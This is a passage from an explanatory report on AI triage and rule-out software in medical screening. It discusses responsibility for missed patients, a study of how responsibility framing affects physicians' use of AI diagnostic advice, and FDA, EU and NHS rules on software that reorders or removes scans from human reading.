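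The strongest case is for holding the health service responsible. It chose the threshold, and it could estimate beforehand how many people with the disease it would send home. In the earlier screening example, the service can't know which five people with cancer it will leave unexamined, but it has accepted that it will miss them in order to do fewer examinations. It is also the only party that can change the threshold, tell patients that no clinician will look at their images, and follow up the people it did not refer.

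A service can reasonably accept some missed patients, as the risk rule shows, but that choice is much harder to defend if most of those patients belong to one group and the service never checked for this.

Liu and Wu (2026) write in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* that, in practice, the burden of responsibility often falls on the individual clinician. They tested how allocating responsibility differently affects doctors' use of AI. Each of 96 physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if the two disagreed. The physicians were randomly assigned to four groups of 24. One group received no statement about responsibility, one had full responsibility, and one shared it equally with the AI's developers. The fourth, "dynamic" group saw a reminder of responsibility when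 the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Making physicians fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses. The dynamic group did significantly better than every other group. The equal group was less accurate than the group that had no statement, but that difference could be due to chance. Its confidence, however, clearly matched its results less well.

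Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, although they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the other groups, yet one had the lowest accuracy and the other the highest. This difference is hard to explain because Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right. The dynamic group's gap of 0.04 is surprisingly small, given that a single case changes a physician's accuracy by 0.10. The study needs to be repeated before a hospital relies on its result, preferably with physicians who face real consequences and see the reminder often enough to tire of it.

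A more basic limit of the experiment for triage is that every physician made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the two could always be compared. A hospital can copy this where clinicians record a first reading before they see the prediction. In rule-out there is no first reading, so no disagreement can trigger a reminder.

### What regulators permit

US rules distinguish prioritising scans from leaving them unread. In 2020 the FDA wrote its class for radiology triage software into federal regulations. Under the definition, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and works alongside standard care, "which remains the default option for all cases". So a manufacturer can't use this class to sell a program that rules out scans without a human reading them.

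In 2018 the FDA also authorised IDx-DR, the retinal program from the US primary care trial, to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the photographs. Its developer had to show that it worked as a diagnostic test, which is a suitable requirement for software whose negative result may be final.

Manufacturers of devices in the triage class must report how accuracy varies with factors "such as lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages, and imaging equipment", according to *FindLaw's* copy of the regulation. The list does not name age, sex or ethnicity, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer how accuracy varies with those too.

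Triage software may also become easier to bring to market. The American College of Radiology describes an October 2025 petition in which a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt some radiology programs, including triage software, from premarket notification. In that step, a company shows that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. An exemption would reduce the checks before sale, but it would not in itself allow triage software to remove scans from the queue.

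To sell a device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, which shows that the device meets EU requirements for the purpose the manufacturer states. EU law has no separate class for software that only reorders a queue. The programs Rudnicka and colleagues tested had a CE mark, or were awaiting one, as moderate-risk devices. The mark does not oblige a screening programme to accept images that no person has read. Spain's AITIC trial kept ordinary double reading as a safeguard.

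In the UK, the rules of the screening programme matter as much as those for devices. The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues say its national guidelines would have to change before an algorithm could replace even one of them. Leaving mammograms unread by any human would be a larger change. English eye screening also still relies on human graders, but the London results make it the stronger candidate for rule-out because the algorithms missed so little of the most dangerous disease in any group.
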